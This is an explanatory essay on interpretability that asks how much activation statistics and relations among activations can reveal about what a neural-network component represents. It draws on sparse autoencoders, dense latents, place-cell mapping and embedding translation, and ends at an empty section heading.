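# Describing What a Neural Network Component Represents and How It Activates

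## Components, activations and what it means to represent something

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process has adjusted. An input such as an image or a passage of text enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer turns one list into the next, and the final list is the output, which might be a label for the image or a probability for each possible next word. Engineers design the training process, but they do not choose what the network learns, and the weights come with no explanation. Interpretability is the effort to provide one. Barez, Wu and colleagues define its mechanistic branch in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as examining a network's internal computations and relating them to its behaviour.

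Much of this work consists of describing single parts of a network. One researcher might report that a part is active on about one word in ten thousand, and strongly when it is active. Another might report that the same part represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Experiments on networks and an old dispute in the philosophy of mind both bear on how much we can learn about a part from figures about its activity, and whether those figures could ever be enough.

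### Components and their activations

A component is any part of a network that researchers study as a unit. It is a function that maps each input to a single number, called its activation. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1, uses the phrase "a scalar function of the input" in its glossary. Some neurons in an early layer of that classifier activate strongly when the image contains a curve with a radius of roughly 60 pixels in one particular orientation. They activate less for a less perfect curve, and do not activate strongly for a straight line or a sharp corner. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at each token (a word or a piece of a word), so a passage of a hundred tokens produces a hundred activations for every neuron.

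Activations are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any input.

Researchers began with neurons, the most obvious units, but many neurons turned out to be poor units because they respond to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition,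 the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen. Each property gets its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons, and the directions are almost perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, one active property looks like faint activity in others, but this interference is a small problem if the properties rarely occur together. A tiny network trained to store five properties in two dimensions kept only the two most important ones when all five were common, and stored more when they were rare. If large networks work this way, the natural unit is the direction, and a neuron is just a direction that lies along an axis. Superposition is still a hypothesis about why neurons in large language models are polysemantic, as Barez and colleagues stress,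 and Bricken and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons even in networks they had trained in a way that ruled superposition out.

Directions are harder to find than neurons because there are infinitely many of them. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that reconstructs the activations of the first. If **x** is the list of activations at one place in the network on one input, the autoencoder approximates it as a sum, **x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …, in which **b** is a constant, the **d**s are fixed directions that together form a dictionary, and each *f* is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much of its direction is added. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large totals of the *f*s, so that nearly all the *f*s are zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry, with its own *f*, is called a latent, and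 *f* is its activation. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Latents need not correspond to individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, a random set of latents had almost no resemblance in meaning to their best-matching neurons.

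That training procedure uses two penalties, one for accuracy and one for sparsity, and produces a numbered list of directions without meanings attached. Barez and colleagues therefore treat naming as a separate step, in which a person or another model collects the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and tries to identify what they have in common. Before that step, a researcher can know a latent's activation on every token of a large body of text and still have no idea what the latent represents.

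### Two uses of the word "feature"

Most of the literature calls these things features, and for years the word has meant both parts of the network and properties of the input, sometimes within one paper. Olah and colleagues write that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which makes features parts of the network. The same essay describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues motivate the term by "the interpretable properties of the input", but elsewhere in their paper curve detectors, which are neurons, "are a feature". They call a satisfactory definition "quite challenging" to create and consider three working definitions without committing firmly to any.

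Recent papers define "feature" differently. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a study of how networks lose what they have learned, a feature is a "pattern in the input data" that a layer encodes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), it is a unit in the autoencoder. The title makes sense only on that reading, since the property of being coffee cannot activate on anything. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reserves the word for characteristics of the input that the network uses, such as having whiskers when the task is to recognise cats. A characteristic that the network extracts but that never influences its output does not count. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) has the least restrictive definition, in which a feature is "simply a subspace", a purely geometric object, and further empirical evidence is needed to establish whether it means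 anything.

Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a given concept and has a causal bearing on it. A newly trained latent that nobody has yet connected with any concept cannot be identified as a feature under this definition, although its direction is already a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether networks contain uninterpreted features only because they define the word differently. Using "component" for the part of the network and "content" for what the part represents avoids this confusion.

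### Vehicle and content

The second of those terms comes from philosophy. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams proposed that the confusion over "feature" comes from conflating a representation's vehicle, which does the representing, with its content, which is what the vehicle represents. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the territory is their content. In an animal's brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of certain nerve cells, and the content might be the presence of a predator. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content could be fur or a dog's head.

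Williams uses the distinction to separate two research questions. The first is what a model represents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is how the model represents it, such as whether the vehicle is a single neuron or a direction, and which layer it is in. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add further questions of both kinds in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. About content, they ask whether language models represent causal facts about real-world entities or merely the grammatical and statistical behaviour of words. About vehicles, they ask which part of a model encodes the language of the text, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts. Methods that suit one question may be useless for the other, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. For example,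 a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate vehicles at once, but researchers still have to discover what each one represents.

They are only candidates because representing, in the philosophers' sense, takes more than being active. Williams and colleagues require that the component have the function of encoding information about something outside the system, and that this information help to drive appropriate behaviour. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any pattern of activations between input and output. Every latent is a representation, or part of one, in this loose sense, but whether it is one in the strict sense has to be established. What makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things is a further question, on which philosophers have rival theories.

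A commenter on Williams's original post thought the difference between model and world was easier to keep straight than the difference between two kinds of features: those that researchers find by their local statistical properties and those that they find by their impact on the whole computation. This second distinction is among the vehicles themselves, and it matters for what follows because a component's statistics and its effects are different kinds of evidence about it.

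### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

A coin's mass depends only on the coin itself, while its status as legal tender depends on a mint, a state and a body of law. Philosophers call properties like mass intrinsic and properties like being legal tender extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's test that a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic ones. An atom-for-atom copy of the coin made in someone's garage would have the same mass, but it would be a forgery rather than legal tender.

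A property can be relational without being extrinsic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating the two terms. Most people have legs longer than their arms, which is a relation between parts of one body and depends on nothing outside it. Similarly, whether two coins are a metre apart depends only on those two coins. In a network, the fact that two latents have nearly parallel directions is extrinsic to each latent taken singly but intrinsic to the dictionary that contains both. A description can therefore include many relations without mentioning anything outside the system.

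A network's weights are intrinsic to it, so an exact copy has the same weights. What a component represents, such as a bridge in San Francisco, seems to depend on things outside the network, much as a banknote's status as legal tender depends on the law. A statement that a latent is active on one token in ten thousand doesn't mention any input, but that figure depends on the text run through the network. An identical copy that processed only recipes might have a very different activation frequency.

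Roughly, a state's content is object-dependent if the state could not have had that content had the object it is about not existed or been a different one. For example, a photograph of one identical twin is a photograph of her because she stood in front of the camera, even if a photograph of her sister would look exactly the same. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether any mental content is object-dependent, and whether there is also a "narrow" kind fixed entirely by what is inside the thinker. A component that activates on text about the Golden Gate Bridge raises the same issue. It could have exactly the same weights and activations in a world where all that text described some other bridge, or one the writers had made up.

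### How much description is enough

Suppose a researcher has a complete record of one latent's activations over a billion tokens, but not the tokens themselves. The record gives how often the latent activates, its peaks and the exact shape of its activation distribution. Have we interpreted a component if we know everything about how it activates but nothing about what it activates on?

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between designating an internal property and interpreting it. It describes a hypothetical property X that researchers can reliably detect, locate in the model, measure, and intervene on with systematic effects. They can refer to X by its coordinates or a serial number, but may still be unable to say in human concepts what distinction it encodes. The researcher with the deleted tokens knows less than this because they have no evidence from interventions.

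By the standard that Bricken and colleagues set for a useful dictionary the answer is plainly no. They want a description of the data on which each latent is active, a description of what changing its activation does further on in the network, and agreement between the two. But this is a statement of what they need from an interpretation, and it does not show that nothing less could count as one. Nor can "interpreted" simply mean "supplied with an English label". Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently and that have no natural human description, and Joshi and colleagues observe that a label may predict correctly when a latent activates on new text without confirming that the latent plays any causal role. Either way, descriptions of a component differ in how much they commit their author to. In order of increasing commitment, they can give:

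1. **Activation statistics:** how often and how strongly the component is active, and the shape of the distribution.
2. **Relations among activations:** which other components are active with it, and how its direction lies relative to theirs.
3. **Activating inputs:** the texts or images on which it is active, and what they have in common.
4. **Effects on outputs:** what the model does differently when someone raises or lowers its activation.
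5. **The function computed:** the rule that takes the component's inputs to its activation, and the part this plays in the larger computation.
6. **The object in the world:** the particular thing, property or kind that the component represents.

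## Describing a component by its activation statistics alone

Activation statistics are the most minimal description of a component. To get them, a researcher runs the network on a large set of inputs, records the component's activation on each one, and summarises the activations without looking at the inputs again. Together, these summaries form the component's activation profile.

### Density, mean, skew and kurtosis

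Density is the share of inputs on which the component is active, which usually means its activation is above zero. The mean is the average activation over all inputs, including those on which the component is inactive. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the distribution. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, skew is the average of ((*a* − μ)/σ)³ over all activations *a*, and kurtosis is the average of ((*a* − μ)/σ)⁴. Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation, so skew is positive when the largest deviations are mostly upward. The fourth power makes every deviation positive and gives extreme values still more weight, so kurtosis is high when a distribution has long tails. The bell-shaped normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

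Suppose a component's activations on ten inputs are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0. It is active on two of the ten inputs, so its density is 0.2. The activations add up to 7, so the mean is 0.7. The skew is about 1.6 and the kurtosis about 3.7, because two values lie far above the rest.

Density also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting a component as active. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, and counted a latent as firing only when it reached 60% of its maximum activation. At that threshold, one latent fires on about 4% of the occurrences of the amino acid tyrosine. When the threshold is lowered to 30%, the same latent fires on 75% of them.

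### The shuffling argument

None of these statistics depends on which input produced which activation. If we move the 4 in the example from the third input to the first, and the 3 from the seventh to the ninth, the density, mean, skew and kurtosis all stay the same. There are 90 ways to place a 4 and a 3 among ten inputs, and all 90 have the same profile. Suppose the third and seventh inputs are in French, the first and ninth are computer code, and the rest are ordinary English. The original component then detects French perfectly, and the shuffled one detects code perfectly. More statistics of this kind would not distinguish the two components, since even the complete histogram of activations is the same for both.

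The argument needs only some pairs of real components with similar profiles and different contents, so it doesn't matter that most ways of shuffling a billion activations give a pattern no real network would compute. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) lists two latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that are each active on 16% of tokens. One mainly affects the model's tendency to produce tokens beginning with R, and the other does the same for T. Three rarer latents in the same layer, each active on 0.6% of tokens, relate to tokens beginning with BR, SL and CU. The full profiles within each group no doubt differ in small ways, but nobody could work out the letters from those differences.

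Without the tokens, a researcher can learn slightly more from the activations in their original order than from the profile. The order shows, for example, whether the activations come in long runs. Sun and colleagues measure this by comparing the average run length with the length expected by chance at the same density. If the record also marks where each text begins, the researcher could identify a component that tracks the distance from the start of the text. But French and computer code both come in long passages, so the order may not distinguish a component that responds to French from one that responds to code either.

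### Ruling out contents

Activation statistics alone cannot establish what a component detects, but they can rule out a proposed description. If 2% of the inputs are French, a perfect French detector is active on exactly those inputs, so its density is 2%. A component with a density of 10% is therefore not a perfect French detector.

The same reasoning sets limits on imperfect detectors. Let *p* be the frequency of the property and *d* the density of the component. At most *p*/*d* of the component's activations can fall on inputs that have the property, and the component can be active on at most *d*/*p* of those inputs. If 2% of inputs are French and the component's density is 10%, at least 80% of its activations are on something other than French. If its density is 0.5%, it misses at least three-quarters of the French inputs. Jedryszek and Crook found a latent that is a nearly perfect detector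 of the amino acid tryptophan. It fires on 97.7% of tryptophan's occurrences and on nothing else. Tryptophan makes up about 1.2% of the positions in their protein data, so the latent's density must be just below that.

These limits are useful only to someone who already knows *p*, which is a fact about the inputs. Passing the test also does not show that a component detects French, because many other properties will occur in about 2% of any large collection of text.

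Researchers often filter latents by density. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. Even with countermeasures, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. A dead latent has no activating inputs to interpret, at least in the text the researchers used. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that modify a text to activate a chosen latent, leaves out latents with a density above 2% or below 0.001% because results for latents that are nearly always or nearly never on could be hard to interpret. It deliberately includes five latents whose activations form two separate humps, a shape that other researchers had associated with high quality.

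### Heavy tails as a sign of meaning

A more ambitious use of the profile is to try to predict from the distribution's shape whether a component has a clear content at all, without finding out what that content is. A reasonable argument for this is that a random direction in activation space picks up small contributions from many unrelated properties, and the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution. A direction that belongs to a single rare property should instead be near its resting value most of the time and occasionally far above it, which gives high skew and kurtosis.

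The clearest support comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), though the models studied were small and are now old. The researchers took five copies of a GPT2 model that differed only in the random seed used for training. For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over the same 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in a medium-sized GPT2 model were universal, and about 4% of those in a smaller one.

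These few neurons were active less often than others in the same layer, and their values before the activation function had very high skew and kurtosis. The other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as a normal distribution does. The universal neurons were usually easier to interpret, as Gurnee and colleagues had guessed.

However, the researchers had to look at the inputs to interpret these neurons. They inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests that each compared a neuron's activations with some property of the text. This let them sort many of the neurons into families. Some neurons activate on one particular word, and others on tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others depend on whether the previous token contained a comma, or respond to medical writing or to places in Canada. Heavy tails are typical of universal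 neurons as a group, so they don't help much to identify a neuron's family.

The matching procedure requires both copies of the model to process the same tokens in the same order. If we shuffled one copy's activations, the correlations would disappear. But the calculation doesn't use the tokens' identities, so replacing every token in the records with a serial number would produce the same 1,253 neurons. Matching therefore uses more information than a profile, because it compares the activations of two components, but it still doesn't identify any inputs.

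The link between shape and meaning is much weaker for latents of sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored latents automatically. One language model read passages on which a latent was strongly active and wrote a description of it. A second model used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The text of the appendix gives correlations with this score of 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, while the table gives 0.20 for skew, 0.15 for kurtosis, −0.09 for the mean and 0.02 for the variance. The discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores and one of 0.15 for about 2%.

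Part of the reason may be that training an autoencoder pushes every latent to activate rarely, whether or not the latent corresponds to anything. A heavy tail is therefore less informative in a latent than in a neuron trained without this pressure. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents but only one can be active at a time. It could reconstruct activations perfectly by spreading its latents evenly through the space. Each latent would activate extremely rarely, but the dictionary would have no interesting structure.

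### Frequency and interpretability

Density predicts interpretability somewhat better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied automatic scoring to autoencoders trained on a larger Gemma model. Interpretability fell as activation frequency rose, whether the autoencoder allowed few or many latents to be active at once.

Jedryszek and Crook saw something similar in Boltz-1, where the inputs are amino acids rather than words. They gave a language model five stretches of protein, four centred on places where the latent fires strongly and one from elsewhere, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A latent passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with one-fifth by chance. They first sampled frequently active latents, and almost none were clearly interpretable. They then sampled less active latents, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and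 17 of 141 passed. Frequency evidently made a difference, but most of the less active latents still failed.

A simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent fired on chose the odd one out slightly more often than the language model did, in 36.3% of trials against 34.3%. So "interpretable" in this study largely means "fires consistently on one kind of amino acid". By the *p*/*d* limit above, a latent that fires on more positions than any one amino acid occupies cannot do that. Some of the failures among frequent latents might therefore come from the test rather than from a lack of meaning.

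A different scoring method can reverse the relationship. Gao and colleagues point out that if a score depends only on whether a latent is on or off, very dense latents are trivial to explain, since "active on any token" is nearly always right.

Latents of equal frequency also vary a good deal. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers tried to predict when each latent would be active from a text embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to summarise a passage. Within every frequency band, they could predict some latents much better than others. Descriptions of both sorts were about equally accurate, so the unpredictable latents were apparently not faulty. The researchers had suspected that latents for syntax and other generic properties would be the hard ones to predict. If they were right, two latents with the same frequency can differ in the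 kind of information they carry as well as in their particular content.

### Dense latents

Many researchers took very dense latents for a fault. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and some are active on as many as half. Latents are supposed to be active only rarely, so one that is active on a third of tokens looks like a failure of training. The texts that activate such latents often have no obvious pattern either. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) acknowledges that the company's researchers had often assumed this activity was uninterpretable noise.

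The sparsity penalty used in training could also plausibly explain the very frequent latents. Smith and colleagues note that a common penalty counts the latents active on each input. Averaged over many inputs, that count equals the sum of all the latents' densities, so the penalty limits the total but not how unevenly it is distributed among them. A few latents can be active very often if others are active less. When Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of a latent's density, the very frequent latents largely disappeared and accuracy fell slightly. But the researchers were unsure whether this was an improvement. The frequent latents might have been meaningful, and the new penalty might have split each of them into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret, which would improve the activation profiles without making the model easier to understand.

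Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They took an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which contains all linear combinations of their directions. They deleted that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, although they should have reappeared if they were a by-product of training. As a control, they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents formed as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

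This is good evidence that the high densities reflect something in the model's own activations, but weaker evidence about individual latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, reports that the dense subspace recurs when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, but the individual latents do not. Sparsity pressure is weak on latents that are nearly always active, so an autoencoder may span the right subspace with directions that each mix several of the model's own variables.

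Most dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Each latent in an autoencoder has one direction for reading the model's activations and another for writing the reconstruction. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the reading directions by that of the writing directions, then kept each latent's largest product. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and −1 for opposite ones, so the product is near 1 if both similarities are near −1. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored more than 0.9. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers found none.

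These pairs probably arise because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from a middle value. A researcher who saw only the profiles would mistake this single variable for two unrelated components. The pairing depends partly on the tool, however. Anthropic found no such pairs among the densest units of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

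Sun and colleagues could do all of this without asking what any dense latent was about. To find that out, they needed other tests, which they used to define six classes:

| Class | Test for membership | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Activity along the latent's direction correlates (above 0.4 in size) with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Inputs |
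| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts fairly well whether the latent is active | Inputs |
| Context-binding | Steering along the latent's direction moves the model's writing towards the matching topic in more than 75% of the cases where the topic changes | Inputs and outputs |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | Outputs |
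| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the latent's reading direction lies among the ten directions with the least direct effect on the choice of next token | Outputs |
| Principal-component | The latent is nearly parallel to the direction along which the layer's activations vary most | Activations only |

Some nullspace latents help regulate how confident the model's predictions are. Only the principal-component class can be identified from activations alone, and Sun and colleagues report that its latents are generally not immediately interpretable.

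Context-binding latents seem to represent different things in different texts. In one passage, one latent in an opposed pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on someone's search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent in a pair and asked a second language model which latent's activating passages the new writing resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the second model judged 2% to 5% of cases unclear when those passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents track whichever topic is current, although they cannot rule out that the latents represent a constant property too abstract for anyone to name.

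Anthropic's researchers looked at the ten densest units in a 30-million-unit transcoder and found plausible interpretations for six. Several concerned basic things like commas, line breaks and words with substantial meaning. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer properties. A latent that tracks a real variable and one that is only a mixture could both be active on 30% of tokens.

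## Inferring content from relations among activations, without the inputs

Relations among activations contain more information than the profile of a single component. A latent for French is likely to be active alongside latents for accented letters and Paris street names, and a latent for code alongside latents for brackets and indentation. If someone deleted the tokens and every label, the records would still show which numbered latents tend to be active together. That pattern might match one someone has already labelled.

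Some newer methods for comparing whole networks work even when the two sets of recorded activations have no inputs in common, unlike Gurnee and colleagues' method for matching neurons.

### Matching two similarity matrices

A similarity matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each item, where each entry gives the similarity of two items. The items can be components, which count as similar if they tend to be active together. They can also be states, which are usually compared by cosine similarity. A state is the full list of a network's activations on one input.

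Suppose a network has three unlabelled states, X, Y and Z, and a matrix of their similarities has 0.9 for X and Y, 0.5 for Y and Z, and 0.2 for X and Z. A second matrix, from another source, has labels, with 0.9 for dog and wolf, 0.5 for dog and cat, and 0.2 for wolf and cat. There are six ways to assign the three words to the three states. To score each one, we multiply each similarity in the first matrix by the corresponding similarity in the second and add the products. The highest score is 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.10, when X is wolf, Y is dog and Z is cat. Exchanging dog and wolf lowers it to 1.01, and the other four labellings score between 0.61 and 0.94.

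Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, uses this rule to match groups of text embeddings. If *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ are the two matrices and π is a labelling that pairs item *i* in the first with item π(*i*) in the second, the best labelling is the one that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) · *S*ᴮ(π(*i*), π(*j*)).

This is the quadratic assignment problem, and trying every labelling quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible labellings. Dar therefore runs an approximate search 30 times and keeps the labelling with the highest score.

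Some labelling always scores highest, even if the matrices describe unrelated things. The three similarities above would fit three chemicals just as well if the chemicals' similarities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A good match is therefore evidence about content only if we already have some reason to think that both matrices describe the same sort of thing.

### Mapping a room from cells that fire together

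A place cell is a nerve cell in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one area, called the cell's place field. Neuroscientists normally find place fields by tracking the animal while they record the cell. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what they could infer about the animal's surroundings from the firing alone. They tested their method on simulated cells.

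Place cells that fire within the same quarter of a second probably have overlapping fields. Suppose A overlaps B, B overlaps C, C overlaps D and D overlaps A, with no other overlaps. The four fields then form a ring around a hole, such as an obstacle that the animal walks around. A theorem in topology shows that the full pattern of overlaps determines the number of holes if the fields are convex. Curto and Itskov simulated 70 cells in each of five square environments with between zero and four holes, and repeated this 300 times with new place fields. At low noise the method was right almost every time. It was still right in more than half of the trials when they moved 10% of each cell's spikes to random times.

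They then estimated distances. Each group of cells that fire together corresponds to the area where all their fields overlap. Two groups are neighbours if they differ by one cell, and the distance between any other two is the length of the shortest path through neighbours. With 90 cells, the average error in distance was 3.6% of the side of the box, less than a third of the radius of a typical place field.

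Besides co-firing, the method uses a good deal of outside knowledge. Curto and Itskov assumed that the place fields were stable, convex, roughly circular and similar in size, and that together they covered the whole environment. Accuracy fell rapidly once the sizes varied too much. They set the distance between neighbouring groups using simulated place fields on a flat surface. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, a review of topological methods in neuroscience, likewise points out that the overlaps give a topological map, but that recovering the geometry also requires information about the size of the fields. Even with this outside knowledge, the reconstructed map had no scale. Curto and Itskov also had to align its coordinates with those of the real box before comparing the two layouts, because the spikes didn't show which wall was which.

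Relations among activations can also show that a proposed kind of content is wrong. When Curto and Itskov pooled cells from different environments, every trial produced higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor cannot have. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* (2021) develops similar tests of whether a population's firing is consistent with a single coherent space. But passing such a test does not show that the cells represent places. If cells responded to particular combinations of pitch and loudness, their firing could overlap in the same way.

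### Decoding movement like a cipher

If someone replaces each letter of an English text with a different symbol, a codebreaker can use the statistics of English to guess, without a translated sample, that the most common symbol stands for E. Penn Engineering describes an experiment that applied this idea to three rhesus macaques as they reached from a central point towards targets around it. Electrodes recorded several hundred neurons associated with arm movement.

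Ordinary decoders learn from recordings that pair neural activity with the movement made at the same moment. The cipher method, known as distribution alignment decoding, works without these pairs. It looks for a linear map from neural activity to movement whose outputs are distributed as much like typical movements as possible. In some conditions it performed about as well as an ordinary decoder, and occasionally better.

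The outside knowledge here is the typical distribution of movements and the fact that the neurons are related to the arm. Without that fact, a researcher would have no reason to match the activity to reaches rather than, say, eye movements.

Symmetry is a problem for this method. If the monkey reaches equally often to evenly spaced targets on a circle, turning every decoded movement by one target leaves the distribution unchanged. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment* (2019) tested a related method on recordings from the same kind of task. Even with only three reach directions, the correct rotation was difficult to recover in some symmetrical cases without local irregularities in the data or some labelled examples.

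### Translating text embeddings without paired texts

Two embedding models usually produce incompatible lists of numbers for the same passage. Learning to translate between the two sets of numbers is easy when both models have embedded enough of the same passages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate without any passages in common. Their method, vec2vec, is meant for someone who has obtained a database of embeddings but has neither the original texts nor the model that embedded them.

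Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. The training had several aims:

- The translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from real ones. A second network tries to tell them apart during training.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return it roughly to where it started.
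- The similarities between translated embeddings should follow those in the target space.

They then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether each was closer to its correct target than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. For models built on different base networks, this was true of 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models, compared with about 0% without translation. The results for models built on the same base network are less impressive, because their embeddings were already so similar that almost all of them matched without translation. On one difficult pair, removing the aim of preserving similarities reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%, but so did removing other parts of the training.

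Translating the embeddings made it possible to recover some of the texts' content. Jha and colleagues used an existing tool to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails.

Dar replicated the translation results with a much simpler method. He sorted each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities using the formula above, and repeated this 30 times. The matches gave him a first estimate of a map between the two spaces, which he then refined. The map is linear and close to a rotation or reflection, so it leaves the distances between embeddings almost unchanged. Accuracy was 96% to 100% in all 20 translation directions. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one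 to seven days on a graphics processor and several attempts because its training is unstable. For one pair of models, Dar's method sometimes found a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy, and needed 30 clusters.

These results are good evidence that text-embedding models arrange passages in much the same way. The attacker in Jha and colleagues' scenario still needs to know that the hidden documents are texts and what language they are in, and needs a second model to query freely. That model provides the labels, because the attacker can give it a known text and see where the embedding lies. The translators were also trained on passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers for both models. When Jha and colleagues applied them to medical records, accuracy for models with different base networks fell to between 1% and 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained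 partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

These methods match whole states. A rotation mixes the individual numbers in a list, so a successful translation does not show which neuron in one model corresponds to which neuron in the other.

### Labellings that fit equally well

The difficulty with evenly spaced reaches is an instance of a general limit. Suppose a labelling π fits perfectly, so that *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) = *S*ᴮ(π(*i*), π(*j*)) for every pair of items. If a rearrangement of the items in the second matrix leaves all its entries unchanged, applying it after π gives another labelling that fits perfectly. Every perfect labelling arises from π in this way, so there are exactly as many of them as there are rearrangements that leave the second matrix unchanged, including the one that moves nothing.

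A network might have seven states, equally spaced around a ring, that represent the days of the week. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven days to the seven states. If similarity depends only on how many days apart two days are, 14 of these assignments fit, because Monday can go at any of the seven points and the week can then run clockwise or anticlockwise. Even with a complete record of the similarities, we could not determine which of the 14 is right.

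Uneven spacing rules out some labellings. If Saturday and Sunday are closer together than any other neighbours, and we know this about the days as well as the points, only two labellings remain, the correct one and a mirror image that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday, and leaves Wednesday in place. If Friday is also closer to Saturday than Monday is to Sunday, only the correct labelling fits. Labelled examples also rule out labellings. On the evenly spaced ring, identifying one point as Monday reduces the 14 labellings to two, and identifying any second point leaves one.

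Real networks have thousands of components and irregular similarities, so exact symmetries are probably rare. Noise could still make two labellings score almost equally well.

A more serious problem would remain even without any symmetry, because nothing in the matrix shows that the points represent days. We could reduce 14 labellings to one only because we had already decided that they did. The same ring, with the same uneven gaps, could represent seven stops on a circular bus route.

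### Recovering hidden variables

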